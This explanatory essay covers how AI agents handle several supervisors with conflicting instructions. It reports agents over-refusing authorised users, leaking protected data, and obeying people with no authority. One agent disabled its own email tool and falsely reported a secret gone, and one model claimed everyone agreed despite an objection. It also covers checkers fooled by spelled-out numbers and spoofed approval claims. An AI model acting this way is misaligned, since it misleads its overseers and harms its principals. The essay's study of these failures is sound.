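| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
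| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had the best average of all 26. No model did best at everything.

### Does conflict itself cause the errors?

Nearly all the models carried out requests less accurately in the scenarios with conflicts. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3, and from 86% to 62% for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. *Org-Agent* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, explains that the score in these scenarios focuses on the requests of the users with the most authority.

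It is tempting to conclude that disagreement confuses the models, but the requests in the conflict scenarios may simply be harder. Yang and colleagues ran a useful check on four older models, in which they gave the model one person's request at a time:

| Model | Everyone present: compatible | Everyone present: conflicting | One person: compatible set | One person: conflicting set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
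| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9 | 73.6 | 87.3 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4 | 77.3 | 86.4 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.3 | 49.7 | 61.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0 | 60.2 | 66.9 | 71.2 |

With no other users left to disagree, most of the gap remained for GPT-5.2, and it grew for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Harder requests probably explain much of the decline in these two models. The gap disappeared for Qwen3-30B, so other users' requests do seem to have caused its decline. The check did not include GPT-5.6 Sol or GLM-5.3, so it is unclear how much of their decline comes from conflict between users.

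The remedies tested also had mixed effects. One added a register of everyone's identity, role and authority, along with a written procedure for settling conflicts. It raised accuracy by 7 points for Qwen3-30B but lowered it by 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the changes for the other two models could easily be due to chance. Another remedy, removing lower-ranking users' requests beforehand, helped GPT-4o mini by 15 points but did not help Qwen3-30B, the only other model it was tested on. A company therefore can't assume that a careful precedence rule will improve its agent.

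Another test gave the highest authority to the people with the most junior job titles, and the prompt explained that authority came from owning the task. Three of the four models did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 7 points lower, which suggests that it relied partly on the titles. This matters for the purchasing company if a junior security officer has the final say on suppliers.

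### Keeping secrets and arranging meetings

The privacy score is the percentage of unauthorised users to whom the model did not reveal protected information or grant access. For Claude Sonnet 5, it fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth, so the share who obtained information or access rose from 0.3% to about 9%. Supervisors may work with the same agent for months, so a single question is a poor test of whether it protects information.

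A model can also score well for privacy by refusing too much, and an agent that never told anyone anything would score 100. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9, but it properly served only about 60% of the authorised users. At the purchasing company, such refusals might often keep the security officer from getting the bank details she needs to check.

The presence of other people had opposite effects on two models. When Yang and colleagues left GPT-5.2 alone with an unauthorised user, it leaked protected information in 32% of conversations, compared with none when authorised users were also present. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by 20 points over a conversation with several people, but by only 7 when it was alone with the same attacker. Tests with one user therefore don't reliably predict how an agent will behave in a group.

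Some models refused access to a protected source but still revealed information from it. In one conversation, an older Claude model refused to give a user access to a protected system, then revealed the session number while still insisting that access was forbidden.

Scheduling meetings was the hardest task. Even GLM-5.3 failed in a fifth of the cases, and its success rate fell from 85% when people stated their availability at the start to 75% when it had to ask them. Keeping track of separate people was apparently harder for the models than finding a free hour. In four models that Yang and colleagues examined more closely, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points when a single organiser spoke for everyone, although the calendars stayed the same.

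In one case, a participant told Llama 3 70B that the proposed time was impossible, and the model wrote that everyone had agreed. If the purchasing agent did this with approvals, an order could go through as unanimously approved even though someone had objected. A program that counts recorded votes would prevent this.

Muses-Bench is limited by its synthetic users, which another language model plays in the conversations about access and meetings. When a weaker model played them, the success rate for meetings fell by 3 to 28 points. Human raters checked only a sample of 60 cases, which they mostly found realistic. The instruction-following task also uses a fixed hierarchy, which Yang and colleagues describe as a benchmark setting, not a recommendation. The task doesn't test whether an agent can follow the budget holder on money and the security officer on suppliers. Because the model sees all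 requests at once, the task also provides little evidence about what happens when a freeze arrives 20 minutes after an order.

### Enforcing the rules outside the model

If a model sometimes ignores the rules, ordinary software can enforce some of them instead. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, describe a system of this kind, which works around an existing model without retraining it. It has four modules:

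1. The *Gatekeeper* looks up what each user may see before the model writes anything. It is an ordinary program that reads a list of permissions, so nobody can talk it into an exception.
2. The *Mediator* uses a language model to plan how to answer each user. The highest-ranking users get what they ask for. The others get it only as far as it is compatible with those requests.
3. The *Workers* are separate calls to the model, one per user. Each sees only its own user's conversation and the part of the plan that applies to that user, so one person can't slip commands into another's conversation.
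4. The *ComplianceChecker*, another ordinary program, inspects each answer before it goes out. It replaces any answer that contains a protected term with a refusal, unless the recipient has permission. If an answer breaks a checkable instruction, it sends the answer back for correction.

Fan and colleagues compared this with the standard Muses-Bench set-up, where one call to the model handles everyone. These are the percentages for four models:

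| Model | Conflicting requests carried out: standard | With Harness-MU | Authorised users served: standard | With Harness-MU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87 | 97 | 60 | 99 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 85 | 96 | 72 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 92 | 70 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 31 | 78 | 26 | 59 |

The privacy score was 100% for all four models.

That perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the ComplianceChecker and the score use the same test. Fan and colleagues count a leak when an answer to an unauthorised user contains a protected term, and the ComplianceChecker blocks any answer that contains one. If the agent reveals a bank account number by spelling it out in words, the checker lets the answer through and the score records no leak. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that such disguises could defeat a search for exact words.

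The gains in carrying out requests are more informative, although the system also corrects its answers with the same programs that later grade them. In the conflict scenarios, these corrections account for roughly half of the improvement for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-35B, but less than a sixth for the other two models. GPT-4.1 nano had already risen from 31% to 72% before any corrections. Planning each answer before writing it in a separate step seems to have helped these other two models most.

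The set-up with Workers made about eight times as many calls to the model as the standard set-up and gave it about five times as much text to process. Fan and colleagues measured this in the access tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, where the set-up with Workers took slightly less time than the standard one because the Workers ran in parallel.

Harness-MU also receives the hierarchy, the permissions and the protected terms in advance, and deciding these is often the hard part in a company. On Monday morning, nobody has yet listed the supplier as dangerous, and the three supervisors may disagree about who outranks whom. If the hierarchy puts the project lead first, Harness-MU will prioritize the lead's instruction to order from the barred supplier. Strict enforcement makes a bad rule more harmful.

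The scores for conflicts also count only the highest-ranking users. On average across all users, Harness-MU met only 14% to 18% of requirements in the conflict scenarios. Much of this shortfall is deliberate, because the system has to refuse lower-ranking users' requests when they conflict with those of the top users. But a high score in the table does not mean that the supervisors as a group got a good result.

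A larger obstacle is that the agent must either buy the sensors or not, even though Harness-MU can give the project lead and the budget holder different answers. Fan and colleagues leave tests of actions with outside effects, such as changes to a database, for future work.

The same principle could still work well for purchases. The payment software can refuse all orders during a freeze and all payments to barred suppliers, whatever the agent tries to do. The model then only has to recognise that a message changes one of these settings. That is easy if the budget holder presses a button marked "freeze", but harder if they write, "Let's go easy on spending this week." Buttons are therefore safer for instructions that others must not override.

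### People who have no authority at all

A precedence rule depends on the agent correctly identifying its supervisors. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when other people give an agent instructions. For two weeks, they ran agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 with email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Each agent had an *owner*, who set it up and controlled its permissions. Twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail, often as *non-owners*, who had no authority.

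The agents did most of what non-owners asked if it didn't look harmful, even when it was of no use to the owner. One agent gave a list of 124 emails to a non-owner who claimed to be short of time, though most of the emails had nothing to do with that person. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number from an email, but disclosed it when the non-owner asked for the whole email. A non-owner's request started a conversation between two agents that lasted at least nine days at the owner's expense.

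In another case, an agent had to weigh its owner's interests against a non-owner's wish to keep a secret. It disabled its own email program, depriving its owner of a working tool, and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, so the secret was no safer.

These cases show what can go wrong but not how often, because the researchers were looking for failures and the agents had unusually wide permissions. Some attacks failed, such as one in which the agent refused to help forge an email. The purchasing company still faces this kind of risk, because its agent reads messages from suppliers all day. A salesperson has no authority over the agent, but if one writes "your budget holder has already approved this", the model may treat the sentence as an approval.

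Shapira and colleagues stress that a displayed name does not prove authority. The company can have supervisors log in and let the software attach their identity to each instruction. The agent should treat anything that arrives by another route, including an email that appears to come from the finance director, as information, not as an instruction. These measures wouldn't help if a thief took over a supervisor's account, so the most expensive orders would still need a second person's approval.

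### Newer tests and another design

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests a related problem, in which an agent represents one principal while talking to someone with other interests, such as a vendor. The agent must keep its principal's secrets without refusing the principal's reasonable requests. The benchmark has 75 items, and the 13 models tested differed sharply on it. The purchasing agent needs this kind of loyalty when it negotiates a price, but because it has three principals, it must first know what they jointly want.

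*μ-Bench* (2026) tests a voice agent in a room where several people speak to it, interrupt it and talk over each other. It expands 100 basic scenarios into 800 test cases by varying the group size, the sound and the follow-up requests. The agent must track who asked for what and reconcile the speakers' goals within each person's authority. Unlike the instruction-following task in Muses-Bench, the benchmark also tests how the agent's questions and refusals affect what people ask for next.

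A company could also give each supervisor a separate agent and let the agents negotiate. Each agent would have to satisfy only one person, as its training prepared it to do. *Worse Together* (2026) found that separate agents often did worse than a single coordinator across four test environments, although the size and even the direction of the difference depended on the model and the situation. Some agents participated less over time, some left work unfinished, and some users' requests either never reached the agent that needed them or didn't influence it. Appointing one agent as team leader could restore performance in controlled tests, but that agent would receive the same conflicting instructions as the original purchasing agent and would also need a precedence rule.

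## When supervisors want different things

The purchasing agent can use a precedence rule to determine whose instruction to follow, but someone has to decide whose view should prevail, and on what. That depends partly on whether the supervisors disagree about facts or about goals. Suppose the project lead wants to buy sensors from a fast supplier and the budget holder prefers a cheap one. They may disagree about whether the cheap supplier can deliver by Friday, in which case its delivery records may settle the matter. But records can't settle a disagreement about whether Friday delivery is worth an extra €3,000 if both supervisors already agree that the cheap supplier can't deliver by then.

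The company can find out whether supervisors disagree about a fact or a goal by asking each of them what they would want if the disputed fact were true, and what they would want if it were false. If the project lead would be happy to use the cheap supplier once sure it would deliver on time, the supervisors disagree only about a fact. Many disagreements involve both, and people sometimes present a goal as a fact. For example, a project lead who simply prefers the fast supplier may call the cheap one unreliable because that argument is more likely to work.

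Social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into one decision, makes a similar distinction. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes *epistemic* voting rules, which assume that there is a right answer and treat each vote as imperfect evidence of it. Condorcet's jury theorem is about such votes, so it does not apply to the disagreement over the €3,000, in which neither supervisor is mistaken.

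### Why more observations may not help

Much research on AI assistants assumes that a system serves one person and must infer that person's wishes from what they say and do. In an *assistance game*, a robot tries to maximise a person's payoff without knowing at first what it is. The person has a strong incentive to teach the robot well, because both are trying to maximise the same payoff. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this to a robot that serves several people, whose payoffs may differ widely. The robot tries to maximise a combination of everyone's payoffs, usually the sum, while each person cares only about their own.

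With one person, a robot can treat odd choices as noise. If the person picks the best option more often than any other, the robot can simply copy the most common choice, and its total loss from mistakes stays limited however long it works. With several people, the loss can keep growing. A follow-up from the same year, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), gives an example that fits our two supervisors if we add a third supplier:

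| Value to | Fast supplier | Middle supplier | Cheap supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project lead | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Budget holder | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both together | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The middle supplier is the best compromise, but neither supervisor would ever choose it alone. An agent that watches each of them place 1,000 orders sees them choose only the fast and cheap suppliers. If it then copies either supervisor, it loses 0.2 on every order. It would learn more from supervisors who sometimes made mistakes, as long as they made small mistakes more often than large ones, because it would occasionally see them choose the middle supplier.

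The agent could ask them to rate all three suppliers instead. But then they would have a reason to lie.

### Reasons to exaggerate

Suppose the project lead and the budget holder each tell the agent what share of orders to send by express delivery, and the agent averages the two figures. The project lead wants 60% and the budget holder wants 40%, so honest answers produce 50%. If the budget holder asks for 20%, the average falls to 40%, which is what the budget holder wants. The project lead can respond by asking for 100%, and the budget holder's best reply is then 0%. The average is back at 50%, but the requests no longer show what either of them wants.

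Fickinger and colleagues show that a common method of learning from demonstrations has the same weakness. The robot pools everyone's demonstrations and looks for goals that would explain them. In a simulation, two simulated people with different goals each guided a robot across a grid of 30 squares. Whether the second person did best with an honest or a misleading route depended on the first person's goals. A computer can find such misleading routes quickly, so the company cannot count on manipulation being too difficult. The simulation shows that a supervisor can benefit from misleading the robot, but it had no human participants and doesn't measure how often supervisors would do so.

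The follow-up also gives the real example of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that learned from the messages people sent it on Twitter. In less than 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. They sent it many extreme messages, which pulled Tay's behavior further in their direction than ordinary messages would have.

A vote, like an average, can reward a supervisor for misreporting their preferences. Suppose three supervisors each vote for a supplier, and the agent breaks ties by drawing lots. The project lead values the fast supplier at 10 points, the middle one at 7 and the cheap one at 0. The budget holder votes for the cheap supplier and the security officer for the middle one. If the project lead votes honestly for the fast supplier, the result is a three-way tie, worth (10 + 7 + 0)/3 ≈ 5.7 points to them on average. They can get 7 points by voting for the middle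 supplier instead, because it then wins.

A better voting rule can't remove this problem entirely. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three outcomes can win and people may rank them in any order, then under every voting rule that doesn't use chance, either one person always decides or someone can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance. With one such rule, the company would draw one supervisor's name and let that person choose. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but in the table above, the agent would never buy from the middle supplier.

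A vote between only two options also gives people no reason to vote dishonestly, although whoever picks the options has much of the power. Alternatively, each supervisor can propose a number and the agent can use the median. If they propose spending limits of €10,000, €15,000 and €25,000, the limit is €15,000. The budget holder who proposed €10,000 can't lower it by proposing €1,000, and would raise it by proposing more than €15,000. Bachmann and colleagues suggest using medians to set the thresholds that an AI system must meet. This method works if everyone prefers limits closer to the one they actually want, but Fickinger and colleagues point out that preferences in real tasks often don't follow this pattern. For example, a project lead may prefer both the cheapest and the most expensive sensor to anything in between.

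### Learning from work instead of words

The two papers by Fickinger and colleagues propose that the AI learn from work whose results people have to live with. The follow-up calls such a mechanism *collegial*. Person *i* then tries to maximise

β · *R*ᵢ(own work) + *R*ᵢ(the AI's action),

where *R*ᵢ is the value of the result to that person, and β is how much the person's own work matters compared with what the AI does later. Lying now has a price.

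In the supplier vote, the project lead gained about 1.3 points by pretending to prefer the middle supplier. Suppose instead that each supervisor places a real order of their own, and the agent counts their choice of supplier as a vote. The project lead now loses 3 points on that order by pretending, and more than recovers the loss only if the agent then places at least three orders, because two would bring a gain of only 2.7 points.

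The main theorem shows that honesty is always best, whatever rule the AI uses to combine people's choices, if people value each option at a whole number from 0 to *M* and β is greater than *M*. On the project lead's scale, *M* is 10, so to meet this condition the supervisors' own orders would have to count more than ten times as much as the agent's. If all orders matter equally and the agent will place 1,000, each supervisor would first have to place more than 10,000, which defeats the purpose of having an agent. The theorem covers the worst case, and a smaller β may often be enough, but supervisors who spend a week teaching an agent that then works for years have a strong reason to mislead it.

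Smaller amounts of work can still discourage lying. With three voters and three options, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that a person can gain by lying for a third of all possible preferences if voting requires no sacrifice. This falls to a ninth if the person's own work matters as much as the AI's action. In their simulation, the strategic person became honest only when β was above about 100.

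These results assume that people know exactly what they want, that their wishes don't change, and that the AI sees what they choose but not how much they value it. One version also assumes that everyone's values add up to the same total, so a supervisor who cares strongly about every order counts no more than one who hardly cares about any.

Honest first choices also don't reveal the middle supplier, so both papers add a way to learn people's full rankings. People take turns choosing, and the robot generally carries out a person's choice only if that person has not made it before, so after their first choice they have to show their second. The robot may stop at any time, so people have a reason to choose their best remaining option each time. The guarantee is fairly weak when there are many options, because the best possible result can exceed the robot's by a factor that grows slightly faster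 than the square root of the number of options.

All of this is theory and simulation. For the purchasing company, the most useful idea is probably to let the agent learn from orders the supervisors placed before anyone planned to buy one. The supervisors had to accept the consequences of those orders and had no reason to use them to influence an agent. However, old orders may reflect old prices and priorities, and they still show only what each person chose.

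### Giving more weight to whoever predicted better

Supervisors may disagree about the facts as well as want different things. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study an agent whose principals differ in both ways. They look for *Pareto-optimal* policies, which nobody can improve for one principal without making them worse for another. John Harsanyi had shown that if the principals share the same beliefs, such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. Critch and Russell prove that if the principals' beliefs differ, the policy should, over time, give more weight to those who predicted the agent's observations better.

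In their example, Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. If a robot divides the cake equally, both get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Neither cares about the colour, but both prefer the second policy because it is a bet that each expects to win.

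For the purchasing agent, suppose the project lead puts the chance that a new supplier delivers on time at 0.9 and the budget holder puts it at 0.3. Their goals start with equal weights of 0.5. If the delivery is on time, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that the person gave to this event:

- project lead: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- budget holder: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

It then divides both by their sum, 0.60, so that the new weights, 0.75 and 0.25, add up to 1. If the delivery is late, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.7, and the weights become 0.125 and 0.875. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but here it changes how much each person's wishes count. If the first delivery is punctual and a second one with the same two forecasts is too, the project lead's weight rises to 0.9.

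The supervisors might accept this beforehand, because each expects to get the better deal. The project lead expects to end up with a weight of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125 ≈ 0.69, and the budget holder, going by their own forecast, also expects about 0.69.

Once the bets are settled, the loser has good reason to want a new arrangement. In the cake example, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, while equal shares would have given them 40 in total. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the arrangement works only if the principals keep to it even then, and they leave the case of principals who can still control the agent to future work. Supervisors can control the agent by definition, so a budget holder whose wishes now count for little can still block every payment.

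The rule also works badly for some supervisors' jobs. Suppose the security officer thinks that 5% of orders are fraudulent, while the project lead thinks that 0.1% are. If they start with equal weights and never change their forecasts, 50 honest orders in a row reduce the security officer's weight to about 0.07. A single fraud then raises it to 0.80, but only after the money has been stolen. The company employs her to prevent rare losses, so it would make little sense to ignore her goals because there have been no losses lately.

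Another assumption is that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Colleagues who discuss a supplier's delivery record will often come to agree, and then they have nothing left to bet on. If they still disagree, the company could use their past forecasts to decide whose predictions to trust, but keep the weights on their goals fixed. The supervisors would give up bets that both expect to win, but the budget holder would not lose influence over the budget by guessing wrong about a delivery. This seems easier to accept, although apparently nobody has tested either arrangement with supervisors.

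### Several bosses, one agent

Economists have long studied people with several bosses. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) analyse principals who independently offer rewards to the same agent. The principals can see the results of the agent's actions but not the actions themselves. One of the paper's examples is a brand manager who answers to both a marketing and a finance vice-president, each with some control over the manager's pay.

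If marketing offers the manager €50 for each advertisement and finance deducts €50 for each, the two incentives cancel out. Each boss can undo what the others offer and replace it with something else. In equilibrium, no boss wants to make another change, so the bosses together pay no more than necessary for whatever the manager does, but they may be paying for the wrong thing. Bernheim and Whinston show that uncoordinated bosses reach an efficient result only if cooperating bosses would lose nothing from being unable to see the agent's work. Otherwise, the lack of coordination generally adds to that loss.

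*Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard, 2009) shows that several bosses can lose control even if they want the same thing. In its model, two legislative committees oversee an agency. The agency knows which of its costs are unavoidable, while the committees see only the total. Each committee can pay for an audit, and both learn the result, so both benefit even if only one pays. If an audit costs €400,000 and would save each committee €300,000, neither will pay for it, although together they would gain €200,000.

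This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, but Gailmard adds a surprising result about better audits. Suppose the purchasing agent is making a hidden mistake, and finding it is worth €1,000 each to the project lead and the budget holder. An audit costs the person who does it €200:

| An audit finds the mistake | Value of a second audit to the person doing it | Number of audits | Mistake found | Joint gain after costs |
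|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | €210 | 2 | 91% | €1,420 |
| 75% of the time | €187.50 | 1 | 75% | €1,300 |

The better audit leaves the pair worse off. As with double checks, a more reliable first audit makes a second one less valuable, so the second is no longer worth €200 to the person doing it. It would still be worth €375 to the two of them together, so they should agree to split the cost. In Gailmard's model, committees also audit when it brings them private benefits, such as publicity, so the company could also give supervisors personal credit for what they find.

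Without a successful audit, the agency in the model also makes less effort under two committees than under one, because each committee ignores how the incentives it offers affect the other. If an audit reveals the agency's true costs, this problem disappears and two committees can do as well as one. This part of the model is doubtful for an AI agent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* keeps the vocabulary of principals, authorised actions and reports, but drops the assumption that the agent has its own interests, which principals must align through incentives. It instead considers misalignment and behavioural drift, meaning that the agent may have acquired dispositions that depart from what its principal specified.

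This objection seems right for the purchasing agent, which the company can't motivate with a bonus. It weakens Bernheim and Whinston's results most, because those results are about rewards. It hardly affects free-riding on audits, which comes from the supervisors' interests, not the agent's. The two supervisors in the example would behave the same way if the hidden mistake were a software fault.

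*Monitoring a Common Agent*, a theoretical paper on financial contracts, finds that investors do very little monitoring when they cannot coordinate or verify each other's monitoring, but monitor excessively when they can. So the supervisors should agree on how much checking is worthwhile as well as who does it.

Some evidence from real organisations suggests that having many bosses does harm. *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and Development* uses data on nearly half a million villages in India, where political and administrative boundaries don't always match, so some officials answer to one politician and others to several. Officials implemented a national rural employment programme about 10% better when oversight was not divided among many politicians. The difference was smaller where politicians could claim credit for improvements, which is roughly what Gailmard's argument about private benefits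 would predict. This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, but the officials were people with careers to consider, so an AI agent might not respond to divided oversight in the same way.

### What a vote can settle

The supervisors could instead settle their differences by voting on how the agent should behave. Bachmann and colleagues treat an AI system as a *social choice function*. It receives a task and the stated preferences of several people, and it produces one result. This makes it possible to judge the system by properties that theorists normally demand of voting rules:

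| Property | What it requires of the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Participation | No supervisor is worse off for having stated a preference |
| Unanimity | The agent never picks an option if all supervisors prefer another that is available |
| Pareto efficiency | The agent never picks an option if another is better for someone and worse for nobody |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which supervisor stated which preference |

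A language model won't satisfy any of these perfectly, so Bachmann and colleagues propose counting violations. To test participation, the company could run 200 old orders with and without the budget holder's preferences, and count how often the budget holder prefers the result produced without them. The company could also compare the agent's normal results with those it produces when it knows nobody's preferences. If all the supervisors prefer the latter, something is wrong with how the agent uses preferences. The paper is conceptual and reports no such tests.

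Passing the tests would not make the agent fair. An agent that always obeys the project lead can be Pareto efficient, and one that ignores everyone satisfies anonymity. Anonymity may not be desirable either, because the security officer should have more say about a forged invoice than about the quality of a sensor. Muses-Bench avoids this problem by telling the model in advance what authority each person has, but a company has to decide this itself.

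A series of votes can be unfair even if each vote looks fair. If the project lead and the security officer usually agree, the budget holder may lose 90 disputes in a row by two votes to one. Researchers who study *temporal fairness* look for rules that balance people's interests over time. Under a proportional rule, for example, a third of the voters should be able to influence at least a third of the decisions, so the budget holder would get their way in about 30 of the 90. This seems reasonable for choosing between honest suppliers but would be a bad way to handle suspected fraud, because the agent might have to pay a suspicious supplier just because it was one supervisor's turn to get their way.

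Voting on every order would be too slow. Bachmann and colleagues consider complex votes generally infeasible while a system is running and suggest that people agree on principles beforehand. The three supervisors could vote once on how much a day's delay is worth, and the agent could apply that figure to thousands of orders. They would still have to settle cases the principles don't cover and vote again when circumstances change.

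A voting rule also doesn't determine who may vote. Suppose two of the three supervisors prefer the cheap supplier and the third prefers the fast one. If the two engineers who install the sensors may also vote, and both want the fast supplier, it wins three to two. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, possibly including the general public, but they leave open how to identify these people and how much weight each should have. They want the weights to be decided democratically too, for example by a council with expert advice. Somebody would still have to choose the council, which in a company would normally be management. Management could also decide directly that the engineers get a vote on sensors but not on payments.

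## Who is responsible when joint supervision fails

Once management has decided who may vote on an order, it still has to settle who answers for the result. Take the forged email that led the purchasing agent to pay a thief €18,000, even though all three supervisors did their jobs. If we ask who was responsible, we could mean at least four things:

- *Responsibility for a task* exists before anything goes wrong. The security officer had the task of looking out for fraud, whether or not any occurred.
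- *Answerability* is the duty to explain afterwards. The finance director can ask the budget holder why the payment went out, and the budget holder owes a reply even if the decision was reasonable.
- *Blame* falls on people who did something wrong without a good excuse. Perhaps none of the three deserves any.
- *Legal liability* means that a court or regulator can make someone pay, or punish them. In many countries, a company has to compensate outsiders for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong.

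People often treat one meaning of "responsible" as if it implied another. Someone who says "She was in charge of fraud, so it's her fault" infers blame from her assigned task without asking whether she could have stopped the payment.

### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*. Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued against holding the person at the top responsible for everything, since that may mean blaming someone who neither caused the harm nor could have known about it. He also rejected holding the whole group responsible, because this ignores the difference between an official who pushed for a bad policy and one who objected to it.

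He preferred to examine each person separately, asking whether their action or omission helped cause the outcome and whether they acted without the excuse of ignorance or compulsion. In his view, people don't become less responsible just because many others contributed too.

By this test, all three supervisors have a fairly good excuse, because none of them knew in time that the new bank account was false. But somebody, who may not be one of the three, decided that the agent could accept a new account by email and that one person would read the log while another blocked payments. Whoever made those decisions could have foreseen the gap.

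### The person nearest the machine

After an accident, people often blame the person closest to the machine. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for someone who is blamed despite having had little control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's cases include Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, in which operators and pilots had to make sense of confusing information from automated systems.

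Some companies may find it useful to have a human overseer they can blame when an AI system fails. Goldenfein argues in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* that laws requiring human oversight also give managers a tool for distributing accountability and liability.

The best-known case involving AI is a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving test car. Two people used to supervise each car jointly, one watching the road and the other keeping track of the software. Uber cut this to one person less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019). On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona.

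The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) recounts that its programmers had not prepared it for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that for about four seconds it kept reclassifying her, for example from a vehicle to a bicycle. It warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to help. But the driver was supposed to be watching the road anyway, and she had been looking down.

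The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) identifies the probable cause as the driver's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against their growing complacency as contributing factors, and attributes them all to an inadequate safety culture. Uber could have reviewed video of its drivers at work but rarely did, and removing the second person from the car made this weakness worse. Fortune reports that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

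Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She was the only person convicted of a crime. Uber reached a private settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, so Chiodo and colleagues slightly overstate the point when they write that both criminal and civil liability fell on the driver and that the law did not hold the company accountable at all.

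The driver seems to have been only partly a moral crumple zone, because she could brake at any time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

 

Her lapse was real but predictable. Watching a machine that almost always drives correctly is dull work that undermines self-control, and a colleague in the next seat would at least have made it harder to look at a phone. Managers who were not in the car decided that she would work alone.

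### Measuring each person's share

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a number for how much a person contributed to an outcome. The *degree of responsibility* is

1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other choices that would have to change before this person's choice alone decided the outcome. If no such change would make it decisive, the degree is 0. When a candidate wins an election 11–0, each voter has a degree of 1/6, because five others would have to switch before one vote mattered. When the result is 6–5, each of the six has a degree of 1.

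Suppose that the agent is about to pay a thief, and none of the three supervisors stops it:

| Supervisors needed to stop the payment | Others who would have to change first (*k*) | Each supervisor's degree |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 1 | 1/2 |
| All three | 2 | 1/3 |

The easier it was to prevent the theft, the more responsible each person who did nothing is. The first row corresponds to a rule of unanimous approval, where one refusal blocks the payment, and the last row corresponds to single approval. The degrees of responsibility in the first row add up to 3, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

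If two people are needed to stop the payment and only the security officer objects, her degree of responsibility is 0. The degree for each of the others rises from 1/2 to 1, because either of them could have stopped the payment by joining her.

If any one supervisor can stop the payment and all three do, each has a degree of responsibility of only 1/3 for the success, because either of the others would have stopped it anyway. Chockler and Halpern see such low degrees as a sign of fault tolerance. Each supervisor in a good safeguard therefore gets little credit when it works, even though each is fully responsible if everyone fails.

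The measure counts how many people would have to change, but not how much power each has. Halpern's later *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes one voter who controls 1,000 votes and may split them, and another who controls a single vote. If both support the winner, the second voter still has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

### Why a causal share is not blame

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave people's intentions and alternatives out of their definition of responsibility. They define *degree of blame* separately, as a person's expected degree of responsibility given what that person believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

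Suppose any one supervisor could have stopped the payment to the thief. The security officer and the budget holder then each have a degree of responsibility of 1. The security officer thought there was a 40% chance that the account was false, while the budget holder thought there was a 1% chance. If both assumed that nobody else would step in, the security officer's degree of blame is 0.4 and the budget holder's is 0.01.

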